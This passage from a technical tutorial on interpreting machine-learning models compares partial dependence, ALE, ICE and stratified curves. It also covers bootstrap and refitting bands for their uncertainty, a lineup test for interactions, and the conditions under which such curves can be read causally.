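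For a second test, they added noise to the outcome and used neural networks with ten hidden units. They generated new data and refitted the network 50 times. The networks fitted well, with a cross-validated R² between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as the noise allowed. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be very useful.

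The true function was additive in both tests, so a model that learned it perfectly would have produced the same partial dependence and ALE curves, apart from a constant. *Model Interpretation* proves that the two curves agree if the prediction function is additive or if the features are independent. Apart from estimation error, they can therefore differ only if the features are dependent and the fitted model contains an interaction. Here the interactions were artefacts of how the tree and the networks extrapolated into the empty corners. A gap between the curves is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the true function has an interaction.

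### Bike rentals and felt temperature

Apley and Zhu also fitted a neural network with 11 features to 17,393 hours of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The network's cross-validated R² was about 0.90. One feature was the felt temperature, which depends on humidity and wind as well as air temperature. In the partial dependence curve, predicted rentals keep rising with felt temperature, even above 40 degrees Celsius. The ALE curve for the same network peaks at about 26 degrees and then falls. Apley and Zhu find the ALE curve more plausible because extreme heat makes cycling unpleasant.

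A curve's plausibility is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer, and felt temperature is difficult to interpret because the network also used air temperature, so its curve shows only part of the effect of heat. If x1 and x2 are always equal, the models x1 + x2 and 2·x1 make the same prediction for every observation, but the ALE curve for x1 has a slope of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The M plot for x1 has a slope of 2 in both. The data can't determine how to divide an effect between two near-duplicates, so it is often better to drop one before fitting.

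ALE also has a version for pairs of features. It accumulates differences of differences, which define an interaction, across a grid of cells, and needs four predictions per row. On Apley and Zhu's laptop, it took less than a second per pair for the bike data, compared with about eight minutes for a two-feature partial dependence surface. The ALE surface for hour and weather runs from about −50 to +60 rentals, a range almost as large as that of weather's main effect, and shows that bad weather reduces rentals most during rush hour.

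Such a surface is easy to misread because it leaves out the features' separate effects. Around midnight, it rises as the weather gets worse, which could suggest that people prefer to cycle in the rain at night. With the separate effects added, worse weather reduces predicted rentals at every hour. If the two features are correlated, many cells contain no observations. Apley and Zhu's software fills these cells with averages from the nearest cells that contain data and can mark them with black rectangles.

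*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) summarizes a black-box model using ALE terms for single features and pairs of features. According to the paper, these terms can be correlated with each other, so their shares of the variation measure only relative importance and do not divide the total exactly.

### The dispute over interactions

Grömping objects to how ALE treats real interactions between correlated features. The true function in her simulation was

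y = 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2

with the same means (10 and 50) and standard deviations (2 and 5) as before. Suppose a model has learned this formula perfectly, so that extrapolation does no harm. For an observation with a given x1, the prediction is a straight line in x2 with a slope of −0.5 + 0.1·x1.

Partial dependence averages this slope over all values of x1. Since their mean is 10, the average slope is 0.5, and

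PD(x2) = 210 + 0.5·x2

ALE averages the slope only over the values of x1 that occur near each value of x2. If the correlation is −0.9, observations with a given x2 have an average x1 of 28 − 0.36·x2. The slope of the ALE curve is therefore

−0.5 + 0.1·(28 − 0.36·x2) = 2.3 − 0.036·x2

and accumulating it gives

ALE(x2) = 2.3·x2 − 0.018·x2² + constant

Repeating the calculation for other correlations changes the ALE curve and the M plot but not the partial dependence curve.

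| Correlation | Partial dependence | ALE, plus a constant | M plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 210 + 0.5·x2 | 2.3·x2 − 0.018·x2² | 228 + 1.94·x2 − 0.036·x2² |
| 0 | 210 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5·x2 | 210 + 0.5·x2 |
| 0.9 | 210 + 0.5·x2 | −1.3·x2 + 0.018·x2² | 192 − 0.94·x2 + 0.036·x2² |

Every ICE curve for x2 is a straight line, but the ALE curve bends whenever the features are correlated. At a correlation of −0.9, its slope falls from 0.86 at x2 = 40 to 0.14 at x2 = 60, so a reader could easily conclude that x2 has a diminishing effect. At a correlation of 0.9, the slope rises from 0.14 to 0.86, although the formula is the same. Similarly, the ALE curve in the four-row example rises and then falls, while each row's ICE curve only rises or only falls.

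Grömping concludes that ALE curves include part of the interaction in the effect of a single feature. She notes that M plots have the same kind of bend, twice as large, and calls ALE plots defective for this reason. Of the three, she finds only partial dependence conceptually convincing.

Apley and Zhu had already discussed a similar case, f = x1·x2, where both features have mean zero, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The partial dependence curve for x1 is flat at zero, while the ALE curve is the parabola

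ALE(x1) = ½·ρ·(x1² − 1)

If ρ is large and positive, x2 usually has the same sign as x1. Raising x1 therefore tends to lower the prediction when x1 is negative and raise it when x1 is positive. Apley and Zhu argue that a parabola may reveal more about this pattern than a flat line. But they doubt that either curve is meaningful when the interaction is so strong. They call the debate "largely academic" because nobody should interpret the separate effects without looking at the interaction.

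Grömping replies that the same reasoning could justify M plots. Her argument goes too far, because an ALE curve is exactly right for an additive model and an M plot is not. But she is right that the shape of an ALE curve partly reflects the correlation between the features. Partial dependence also depends on the data, though in a simpler way. If x1 had a mean of 5 instead of 10, the partial dependence curve for x2 would be flat.

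People disagree about which curve to use largely because they have different purposes. Partial dependence is better for auditing how a model responds when one feature changes independently of the others, and for models that can be trusted to extrapolate. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots are better for learning how predictions change around real observations when the model is unreliable elsewhere.

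Grömping's own results show why this matters for forests. At a correlation of −0.9, the partial dependence curve for her less accurate forest was nearly flat. The ALE curve for the same forest rose at roughly the correct average rate in the middle of the range and fell slightly at the ends, where there were few observations. She acknowledges that the conceptual flaw seems less serious for such models, but she isn't confident that ALE always estimates something reasonable.

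### Reading an ALE curve

Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve as the path of a single observation as its feature of interest moves across the whole range. Even in an additive model, such a path could lead far outside the data support. In the four-row example, no row follows the whole curve. The first part describes rows A and B, the middle describes row C and the last part describes row D.

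Reading the curve one interval at a time is safer. Among observations with x1 between 3 and 4, for instance, raising x1 by 1 lowers the prediction by 2. The analyst can make this reading more obvious by plotting the average change in each interval as a separate short line, as Apley and Zhu do in one illustration. The accumulated curve shows the overall shape better.

Like partial dependence curves, ALE curves can hide opposite effects. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, slopes of −5 and +5 occur in every interval, so the ALE curve would also be nearly flat. ALE extrapolates less than partial dependence, but the analyst still needs ICE curves or separate curves for groups to find interactions.

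### Separate curves over limited ranges

Grömping's stratified partial dependence deals with correlation and interactions together. The analyst divides the rows into groups by a second feature, for example at its quartiles, and calculates a partial dependence curve for each group from that group's rows alone. Each curve is drawn only over the range of the feature of interest in its group. The analyst chooses the groups, whereas regional effect methods find groups with different curve shapes by a search.

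Grouping the four rows by x2 gives one line that rises from 12 to 14 as x1 goes from 1 to 2, and another that falls from 4 to 2 as x1 goes from 3 to 4. The slopes are +2 and −2, as in the formula.

| x1 | Partial dependence | M plot | Uncentred ALE | Stratified, x2 = 0 | Stratified, x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 12 | not drawn |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 2 | 14 | not drawn |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 0 | not drawn | 4 |
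| 4 | 10 | 2 | −2 | not drawn | 2 |

The stratified curves have the same heights as the M plot, but no line connects 14 to 4, so they don't suggest that raising x1 from 2 to 3 lowers the prediction by 10.

Grömping first tried the method on her less accurate forest. She divided the observations into quarters by x1 and plotted the effect of x2 in each quarter. The curves rose in the upper three quarters but fell slightly in the lowest. In the true formula, x2 has a positive effect whenever x1 is above 5, as it is for more than 99% of the observations. The slight fall is therefore an error in the forest's predictions, and grouping the observations could not correct it.

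She then used the method on her random forest for the 392 cars, grouping them into fifths by horsepower to examine the effect of engine displacement. In the least powerful fifth, predicted miles per gallon fall steeply as displacement increases. In the most powerful fifth, the curve is quite flat, apart from an initial drop that has little support in the data. Her linear model with interactions also shows a fall for low-powered cars, but a slight rise for high-powered ones. Both models show a smaller effect of displacement in powerful cars, but they differ on its direction.

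Displacement has a correlation of 0.95 with the number of cylinders and 0.93 with weight. Grömping notes that grouping by horsepower also partly groups the cars by these features, which reduces extrapolation further. Some extrapolation remains, because the calculation can still pair a light car with the engine of a heavier one in the same fifth. Using more groups would help, but each fifth already has only about 78 cars.

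If predictions are slow to compute, ALE can approximate each group's partial dependence curve with only two predictions per row. The analyst shuffles the feature of interest among the rows within each group, which removes its correlation with the other features there, and then computes an ALE curve. This curve extrapolates in the same way as partial dependence, because the shuffled rows contain the same unlikely combinations of feature values. For the fuel data, Grömping found that the approximation worked quite well.

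Despite its similar name, StratPD is a different method that uses no predictions from the model (*Technical Report*, 2019). It groups observations with similar values of the other features, estimates how the observed outcome changes with the feature of interest within each group, and accumulates these slopes. In the four-row example, the slope is 0 between rows A and B and −4 between rows C and D, while the model's slopes are +2 and −2. StratPD is therefore useful for studying the data but not for auditing a model.

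### Combining curves and newer proposals

An analyst can use more than one curve. *TWICE* (Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia, 2026) uses both partial dependence and ALE to interpret boosted trees that predict wages in Portugal from worker and firm characteristics. Predicted wages rise with firm productivity, and the effect of time with an employer varies with the worker's qualifications. The well-known wage premium at large firms disappears once the model accounts for the other characteristics. An M plot for firm size would probably still show the premium, because larger firms employ more highly skilled workers.

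Zhu and Apley (2025) turn ALE curves into importance scores in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. The simplest score is the variance of a feature's ALE curve over the observations. For x1 in the four-row example, it is (0 + 4 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2, whereas the partial dependence curve gives 0. Because this score misses effects that cancel within an interval, they also propose path ALE, which accumulates individual changes along many paths through the data before summarizing them. In their tests, path ALE ranked features similarly to established methods when the model extrapolated well, and more reliably when the model extrapolated poorly.

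Zhu and Apley also suggest checking what share of the variation in the predictions the ALE curves and two-feature surfaces together account for. If the share is well below 1, the model contains substantial interactions among three or more features, which none of these plots can show.

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) criticizes ALE for accumulating numerical errors and for producing a stepped curve that doesn't extend beyond the observed range. For many users, stopping at the edge of the data is an advantage. The paper's alternative, for neural networks, estimates one function per feature from the last hidden layer, so it needs access to the network's internals. It also runs the network on inputs in which every feature but one is set to zero or another baseline. If the features are strongly correlated, those inputs may be far from the observed data.

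## Checking whether a shape is stable

Partial dependence, ALE and stratified curves describe one model fitted to one sample of data. With another sample, a peak in the curve might move or disappear. This matters little for an audit of a model already in use, but anyone who wants to learn about the data needs to know how much of the shape would reappear with a different sample.

### Averaging, refitting and bias

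Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, treat a partial dependence curve as an estimate of the curve that the true function would have. The estimate can be wrong for three reasons:

- **Averaging error:** The curve averages over a limited number of rows, not the whole population.
- **Refitting error:** The same algorithm would have learned a somewhat different model from another training sample.
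- **Bias:** The algorithm's models are wrong in the same direction on average, as when a straight line is fitted to a bend.

At any value of the feature, if the averaging rows are independent of the training data,

expected squared error = bias² + refitting variance + averaging variance

Heiß and colleagues measured these parts in simulations where they knew the true function. In one simulation with independent features, they fitted tuned boosted trees to 1,250 rows and averaged the predictions over the same rows. For a feature with an interaction, refitting contributed 96% of the curve's variance (0.0209 of 0.0217).

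In another simulation, the true function was x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, and x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9. The curve for x1 from tuned boosted trees had a typical bias of 0.54, but its standard deviation between refits was only 0.11. A band based on that variation would have been narrow and in the wrong place. A smooth model with pairwise interaction terms had a squared error about 34 times smaller, so the problem was the choice of algorithm rather than a lack of data.

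### Why the spread of ICE curves is not a confidence band

The spread of ICE curves around a partial dependence curve shows how much observations differ from each other. It is not a margin of error for their average, though it can look like one. If the four-row example had 400 rows, half of them with each value of x2, the ICE curves would still have slopes of +2 and −2, but the standard error of the average slope would be only 2/√400 = 0.1.

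The cloud of ICE curves can also be too narrow. In a model with a single feature, all the curves coincide, even if the model has learned only noise.

To get a band for the averaging error, the analyst can bootstrap the rows while keeping the model fixed:

1. Compute the ICE curves once.
2. Draw n of the n curves at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the drawn curves.
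4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. At each grid value, mark the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages.

This takes no new predictions. In the four-row example, the slope of each average is 2 minus the number of drawn rows with x2 = 1. It is 0 in 6 of 16 cases, +1 or −1 in 4 cases each, and +2 or −2 in 1 case each. The 95% interval therefore runs from −2 to +2, so four rows are too few to determine the direction of the average effect in the population.

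The prediction function stays the same, so this band omits the error from refitting the model. With a million rows, the band would shrink almost to a line, even if training on another sample would have produced a very different curve. It suits an audit of a fixed model but is much too narrow for most other purposes.

Some models, such as Gaussian processes, estimate their own uncertainty. Bands based on these estimates include the model's uncertainty but leave out averaging error. Molnar and colleagues found that such bands, meant to contain the right value 95% of the time, did so only 66% to 71% of the time for Gaussian processes and 34% to 35% for a correctly specified linear regression. They attribute the low coverage to the missing averaging error. For the linear regression, the low coverage is less serious than it sounds, because without interactions, averaging error only moves the whole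 curve up or down.

### Refitting on bootstrap samples

To include the refitting error, the analyst has to fit the model again. Cook, Gupton and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values*, do this as follows:

1. Choose one grid and keep it for all repetitions.
2. Draw n rows with replacement, including their outcomes.
3. Fit a new model to these rows.
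4. Compute its partial dependence curve from the same rows.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then take percentiles or the standard deviation of the curves at each grid value.

They tried this on 3,000 observations simulated from a linear function. The table shows the average slope of each curve, with the bootstrap standard error in brackets.

| Feature | True slope | Linear regression | Boosted trees |
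|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1.02 (0.01) | 0.62 (0.28) |
| x2 | −2 | −2.01 (0.01) | −1.55 (0.51) |
| x3 | 10 | 10.02 (0.01) | 8.68 (1.45) |
| x4 | 0 | 0.00 (0.01) | −0.01 (0.10) |

For the linear regression, the bootstrap standard errors nearly match those from the usual formula (0.012 and 0.013). The boosted trees underestimate the three real effects by 13% to 38%, which Cook and colleagues attribute to flatter curves near the ends of each feature's range. Refitting can't correct this, since every new ensemble tends to have the same flat ends. The errors in the last column average the errors at separate grid points, so they don't show how precisely the average slope is known.

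Each repetition should include every step that used the data, such as tuning and feature selection. Otherwise the band leaves out the uncertainty from those choices. If a bootstrap sample is split for tuning, copies of the same row can end up in both the training and validation parts. Keeping all copies of a row in the same part prevents this.

### Repeated splits with a correction

Molnar and colleagues average the curves from several refits and put a band around the average. With repeated train/test splits, the procedure is:

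1. Randomly choose about 63% of the rows for training and keep the rest for testing.
2. Fit the model to the training rows and compute its curve from the test rows.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are m curves, for example 15.
4. At each grid value, compute the mean and the variance s² of the m heights.
5. Draw the band at

mean ± t · √[(1/m + n₂/n₁) · s²]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training and test rows, and t is the 97.5th percentile of a t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, about 2.14 for 15 refits.

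Nadeau and Bengio proposed the term n₂/n₁ as a correction for estimates of model performance. It is needed because the refits are not independent: any two training sets share many rows. Without it, the band would shrink towards zero as m grew, even though the analyst had collected no new data. With 15 refits, 1/m is 0.067 and n₂/n₁ is 0.58, so the correction makes the band about three times as wide.

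Molnar and colleagues tested the bands on a linear and a nonlinear function, with 100 or 1,000 rows and three algorithms (linear regression, single trees and random forests). They repeated each experiment 10,000 times and counted how often a 95% band contained its target.

| Method | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 38–59% | 86–98% |
| Train/test splits | 33–51% | 80–95% |

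When they drew entirely new data for every refit, coverage was 95% without correction, which confirms that the shared rows cause the problem. The correction is approximate, but omitting it is clearly worse. Coverage fell as they added refits, and the bands barely narrowed beyond about 20, so they recommend about 15. The percentile bands of Cook and colleagues don't have this particular problem, because they show the spread of the refitted curves without dividing it by the number of refits.

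None of these bands accounts for bias. The tests measured how often the bands covered the algorithm's average curve over many samples, not the true curve. Straight-line regressions fitted to the nonlinear function therefore reached about 90% coverage with the corrected bootstrap, even though no straight line could match that function.

Molnar and colleagues also applied the method to a random forest that predicts heart disease from 918 records. In an M plot for age, the predicted risk increased strongly around 55, with a small bump around 50. After 15 refits, the increase remained, but the bump was smoother and the band was wider than for the single model. A researcher who saw only the first plot might have looked for a medical explanation of the bump.

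### Pointwise and simultaneous bands

All the bands so far are pointwise, which means that the 95% applies to each grid value separately. The chance that the band contains the whole target curve is lower. If the errors at 20 grid values were independent, it would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Neighbouring errors are usually similar, so the real figure tends to be higher than 36% but still below 95%.

A pointwise band is enough for a question about one value chosen in advance, such as the predicted risk at age 60, but a claim about the whole shape needs a simultaneous band. With several hundred refits, the analyst can build one by finding each refitted curve's largest distance from the mean curve, measured in standard deviations. The 95th percentile of these distances replaces the usual multiplier of about 2 at every grid value. With only 15 refits, the analyst can instead divide the 5% error rate by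 the number of grid values. For 20 values, this raises the t multiplier from 2.14 to about 3.7.

Many claims about shape are simpler to check by computing the relevant difference in each refit. Suppose the curve falls by about 2 between ages 40 and 60 in every refit, while its overall height varies by 5 in either direction. A band around the heights would be wide enough to contain a flat line, even though the fall is stable. Centring each curve before computing the band also removes the variation in height.

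Bands around the slope show where an effect may disappear. In data on house sales in Ames, Iowa, Cook and colleagues found that a neural network's slope for age was indistinguishable from zero for houses older than about 80 years. Age may still matter for those houses, since a band can be wide enough to include zero simply because there is too little data.

### Training rows or held-out rows

Heiß and colleagues (2026), in whose simulations averaging over the training rows added negligible bias, also measured how much the choice of rows affects a curve's variance. They compared three approaches: fitting and averaging on all rows, fitting on 80% and averaging over the other 20%, and five-fold cross-validation, which averages the curves of five models, each computed on the fold left out when fitting that model. The table shows the variance of the curves for one interacting feature, using boosted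 trees deliberately overfitted to data sets of 1,250 rows.

| Rows in the average | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows | 0.086 | 1.02 |
| Held-out 20% | 0.112 | 4.66 |
| Cross-validation | 0.046 | 0.66 |

The held-out curves did worst because they used only 250 rows. The small sample hurts ALE most, since each of its 100 intervals contains only two or three rows. With well-tuned models, the choice of data made little difference to the total error of partial dependence.

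Training rows are therefore a reasonable default for auditing a model, and cross-validation is a reasonable default for learning about the data. The simulations covered at most seven features and two types of model, so someone with hundreds of features should compare the training and held-out curves. These results don't apply to partial residuals, which still need held-out outcomes.

### When equally accurate models disagree

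Comparing an algorithm with others can sometimes reveal bias that refitting it alone can't. If two algorithms give clearly different curves even after you average each algorithm's curves over many refits, at least one of them is biased.

Cook and colleagues compared five models of the Ames house prices. Four had almost the same cross-validated R², between 0.837 and 0.842, but gave different curves for age. In the linear regression, the price falls at a constant rate. In the random forest and the boosted trees, it falls steeply for about 30 years and then much more slowly. In the support vector machine, it falls for about 50 years, levels off and rises again after 100. All four support the claim that prices fall over the first few decades. The rise after 100 years appears in only one, so the analyst shouldn't report it as a finding.

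Disagreement of this kind is common. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the ten best models for each of 81 data sets. In one data set, a feature ranked first in importance in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another with nearly identical accuracy. This concerns feature importance, not the shape of the features' effects.

In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) automatically trained up to 22 models on each of 35 regression data sets and kept those with an error within 5% of the lowest. They averaged the partial dependence curves of these models and bootstrapped the models to get a 95% band around the average. More than one model qualified in 29 data sets, and in 15 of these the band contained less than 70% of the best model's curve.

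This result probably overstates the disagreement. The band is for the average curve, so it gets narrower as more models qualify, even if their curves differ as much as before. With only two models, it stretches from one curve to the other, so it almost always contains the best model's curve. That may partly explain why Cavus and colleagues found lower coverage where a larger share of the models qualified. In the forest fires data, the band from 21 models contained only 14% of the best model's curve, but the band's average width was 5.9, compared with a typical prediction error of 113. Plotting every model's curve as a thin line shows the size of the disagreement more directly.

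### A lineup test for interactions

Bands show whether an average curve is stable. A different question is whether the differences between ICE curves reflect a real interaction, since a flexible model can also learn false interactions from noise. Goldstein and colleagues test this by hiding the real plot among plots from data without the interaction, much as the police place a suspect in a lineup:

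1. Fit an additive model g(x1) + h(u) to the data, where x1 is the feature of interest and u is the remaining features. Backfitting does this by fitting g to whatever h leaves unexplained, then h to whatever g leaves unexplained, until neither changes much. The function h may contain any interactions among the remaining features.
2. Compute the residuals of this model, resample them at random and add them to its predictions. This gives artificial outcomes in which x1 has no interactions. If the noise is larger for some rows than others, leave each residual's size in place and shuffle only the plus and minus signs.
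3. Fit the original type of black-box model to the artificial outcomes.
4. Draw its ICE plot in the same style as the real one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 19 of these null plots, and insert the real plot at a random position.
6. Ask a viewer to pick the plot that looks most different.

If the viewer picks the real plot, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. The null plots come from the same algorithm and feature values, so they show how much the curves spread because of noise and extrapolation alone.

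In the depression trial, where the curves for treatment crossed, Goldstein and colleagues could clearly identify the real plot, so they rejected additivity. The result was much weaker for pH in the neural network for white wine. Two plots stood out for their wide range and strong curvature: the real plot and a null plot that a viewer could easily have chosen instead. Goldstein and colleagues call this only modest evidence of an interaction, although the original plot had seemed to show clear differences between wines with high and low alcohol content.

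If x1 has no interactions and the null plots are realistic, the real plot resembles the other 19, and a viewer has a 5% chance of picking it. This false alarm rate holds only if the viewer has never seen the real plot and makes a single choice. Goldstein and colleagues knew which plots were real and don't report showing the lineups to anyone who didn't, so their verdicts are more demonstrations than formal tests.

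The level also depends on the additive model in step 1. If h overfits, its residuals are too small, the artificial data contain too little noise, and the null plots may look too tidy. The real plot could then stand out even when there is no interaction.

A correct choice doesn't mean that the interaction is 95% certain, and it doesn't measure the interaction's size or identify the other feature involved. An interaction may also be too weak to see, so a wrong choice doesn't prove additivity. An analyst who tests 20 features without interactions should expect about one false alarm. Showing the same lineup to more people doesn't solve this, since they would all see the same chance patterns. Using 99 null plots would lower the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100 per feature, but the viewer would have to compare 100 plots each time.

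## When a curve can be read as cause and effect

Even if a partial dependence curve keeps its shape every time the model is refit, it may not show what would happen if someone changed the feature. Zhao and Hastie explain when it does.

Their argument starts from a coincidence between two formulas. In 1993 Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of causality, published the back-door adjustment formula. It gives the average outcome if someone set x1 to the same value for everyone, an action written as do(x1):

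E[y | do(x1)] = ∫ E[y | x1, u] p(u) du

Here u is a suitable set of other variables. Partial dependence has the same form, with the prediction f(x1, u) in place of E[y | x1, u], the average outcome at those feature values. A regression model estimates this average. If the estimate is accurate and the remaining features are a suitable set, the curve shows the average effect of setting x1.

### What makes the features suitable

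A causal diagram represents each variable by its name and draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. Suppose that age affects both how much people exercise and how much they weigh, and that exercise also affects weight:

exercise ← age → weight

exercise → weight

The first line is a back-door path, a route from the feature to the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the feature. Age is a confounder, a common cause of exercise and weight, so it makes them correlated even if exercise has no effect on weight. Including age in the model blocks the path, because the model then compares people of the same age.

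The causal reading has three conditions:

1. The remaining features block every back-door path between the feature of interest and the outcome.
2. None of the remaining features is a consequence of the feature of interest.
3. The model is accurate wherever the calculation queries it, including at any combinations outside the data support.

Adding more features doesn't always help with the first condition. In one of Zhao and Hastie's diagrams, the following path runs from x1 to the outcome:

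x1 ← x3 → x4 ← x5 → y

The path is harmless if the model leaves out x4. Including x4 opens the path, because x3 and x5 become correlated among observations with the same x4. For instance, if x4 is the sum of x3 and x5, then among observations where x4 is 10, a higher x3 always means a lower x5. But x4 is also a direct common cause of x1 and y in this diagram, so the model must include it. Also including x3 or x5 closes the path.

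A curve can also misrepresent a feature's effect when the model uses consequences of the outcome as features. Suppose y is x plus noise, and w is y plus independent noise of the same variance. The best prediction of y from both features is ½·x + ½·w, so the partial dependence curve for x has a slope of ½, although raising x by 1 raises y by 1. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* gives a simulated example with five features, three of which don't cause the outcome. A linear model explained 94% of the variance and gave all five features coefficients of about the same size.

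The outcome may also cause the feature. Zhao and Hastie imagine a teacher who predicts hours of study from grades. The curve rises, but giving a student a few extra points won't change how long the student has already studied. The back-door path is a single arrow from the outcome to the feature, so no other feature can block it.

### A feature that passes the effect on

A mediator is a variable through which one feature affects the outcome. Let m be a mediator between x and y:

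m = x

y = x + 2·m

If someone raises x by 1, m also rises by 1, so y rises by 1 + 2 = 3. If a model has learned the formula for y, its partial dependence curve for x has a slope of only 1, because partial dependence changes x but leaves m at its observed values.

The 3 is the total effect of raising x and letting m respond, while the 1 is the direct effect of raising x and keeping m from changing. Someone deciding whether to change x usually wants the total effect, which the curve would understate by two thirds.

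Because x and m are identical, no algorithm could learn this formula from data alone. The models x + 2·m, 3·x and 3·m fit equally well, but their partial dependence curves for x have slopes of 1, 3 and 0.

Some independent variation in the mediator m makes the formula learnable, but the curve still shows the direct effect rather than the total effect, however much data there is. Dassen, in *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, fitted random forests to data simulated from y = x + z + noise, where z was x plus noise. The total effect of x is 2 per unit. The partial dependence curves were shallower than that in every setting, and were furthest off with the most data (10,000 rows) and the most noise. This makes sense because those forests could best separate x from z, so their curves came closest to the direct effect of 1.

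Dassen also reversed the causal direction between the features, so that x was z plus noise. The formula for y stayed the same, but z was now a confounder instead of a mediator, and the total effect of x fell to 1. The curves matched this effect fairly well except at the ends. A model can therefore learn the same formula and produce a curve with the same slope in both cases, but that slope equals the total effect when z is a confounder and only half of it when z is a mediator. To tell which case applies, the analyst needs to know which feature causes the other.

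If z is a mediator, the analyst can estimate the total effect of x by refitting the model without z. But the refitted model can't show the effect of z. The original model gives the correct curve for z because it includes x, which confounds the relationship between z and y. Two curves from the same model can therefore need different causal interpretations, and an analyst who wants total effects may need a separate model for each feature.

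Establishing only whether a feature is a direct cause takes less knowledge, because the analyst doesn't need to know how the features affect each other. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* proves that, under certain assumptions, a feature with a non-zero average effect on the predictions is a direct cause of the outcome. The main assumptions are that the data include all relevant variables, that no feature is a consequence of the outcome and that the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. Variables missing from the data can still produce false positives, and opposite effects that cancel can hide a direct cause.

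### An omitted confounder

A model can't adjust for a confounder that it doesn't contain. scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects* demonstrates this problem by simulating the effect of a college degree on hourly wages. A simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how large the error can be. Suppose ability is either 0 or 1, each for half the population, and

wage = 20 + 3·degree + 10·ability

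Of the people with high ability, 80% have a degree, compared with 20% of the others. A model with both features can learn that a degree adds 3. If ability is missing from the data, the best prediction is the average wage in each group:

with a degree: 20 + 3 + 10·0.8 = 31

without a degree: 20 + 10·0.2 = 22

The partial dependence of the wage on the degree now rises by 9, three times the true effect. Testing the model on new people won't reveal the error, because 31 and 22 are the right predictions for someone whose ability is unknown.

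### Pollution and distance in Boston

Zhao and Hastie applied their conditions to the Boston housing data, which researchers collected to find out how much people would pay for clean air. They fitted a random forest, boosted trees and BART to the home values, then plotted partial dependence on the concentration of nitric oxides. Predicted values hardly changed until the concentration reached about 0.67 on the scale of the data, then dropped. In the forest's ICE plot, all the curves dropped sharply at about the same concentration.

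To read the drop as an effect of pollution, Zhao and Hastie assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other features, such as crime, industry and the age of the homes. They consider this reasonable because pollution is more likely to result from those features. They also assume that the features block every back-door path. They call these assumptions their own subjective judgment and leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.

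The first assumption is debatable. The model also includes the percentage of lower-status residents, and if dirty air drives wealthier residents away, that percentage is partly a consequence of pollution. The curve would then omit the part of pollution's effect that comes through this change in residents.

Zhao and Hastie's second example is the distance to Boston's employment centres. A simple scatterplot shows higher home values farther from the centres. They took this as the total effect of distance, since the other features are unlikely to have caused an area's location. The ICE curves, which hold the other features fixed, instead show predicted values falling as distance increases, although the fall is substantial only very close to the centres. Their explanation is that people pay more for a short journey to work, while city districts have other disadvantages, such as crime, that lower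 prices.

Both plots can be right, because one shows the total effect and the other the direct effect. The direct effect requires the extra assumption that the mediators and the outcome have no hidden common causes (Zhao, 2024, *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*). This assumption would fail if, for example, poor public services both raised crime and lowered home values.

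### From an average to one person

At best, an ICE curve shows the average response to a change among people who share one person's remaining features, not how that person would respond. Even this requires the conditions above to hold for people with those particular features, because errors that cancel when the curves are averaged remain in the individual curves. Zhao and Hastie warn that the name "individual conditional expectation" can mislead when some of the remaining features are consequences of the feature of interest.

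Reading the curve as one person's response also requires assuming that everyone with the same recorded features responds the same way. Suppose two patients have identical records, and a drug would raise one's score by 6 and lower the other's by 2. Even a perfect model gives both patients the same curve, with a rise of 2, which is wrong for each of them.

Randomization doesn't remove this problem. In the randomized depression trial, each patient received only one of the two treatments, so the data include an outcome for only one end of each patient's line.

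### Carrying a change through the other features

If the feature of interest affects other features, the analyst can let them change too. *Causal Dependence Plots*, by Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, does this with an explicit causal model of the features. The total dependence plot takes three steps:

1. State which features cause which, and give a formula for each feature that the feature of interest affects.
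2. For each row, set the feature of interest to a grid value and use the formulas to update the features that depend on it. Keep the row's own deviation from each formula.
3. Predict, draw and average as for ICE and partial dependence curves.

The model is again x + 2·m, but m is now x plus noise. A row with x = 2 and m = 2.5 has noise of 0.5 and a prediction of 7. Setting x to 3 while keeping the noise fixed raises m to 3.5 and the prediction to 10. This rise of 3 is the total effect of x. If m instead stays at 2.5, the prediction rises to 8, as on the ordinary ICE curve. This rise of 1 is the direct effect of x on the prediction, and *Causal Dependence Plots* proves that ICE and partial dependence curves always show the direct effect.

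In the four-row example, the causal model determines which plot shows the effect of changing x1. If x2 is the safety valve that x1 opens, every row follows the M plot. If x1 doesn't affect x2, the rows average to the flat partial dependence curve.

The difference can also matter in real data. One neural network predicts the level of a protein in human cells from the levels of others. Its total dependence curve for the protein PKA rises, while its partial dependence and ALE curves fall. The causal model used for the total dependence curve came from existing biological knowledge.

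Total dependence is only as reliable as the assumed causal model. The analyst needs formulas as well as arrows, but only for the features that the feature of interest affects. When the arrows are uncertain, the analyst can draw the plot under several plausible causal models to see how much the curve depends on the choice of arrows, though the resulting range covers only those models.

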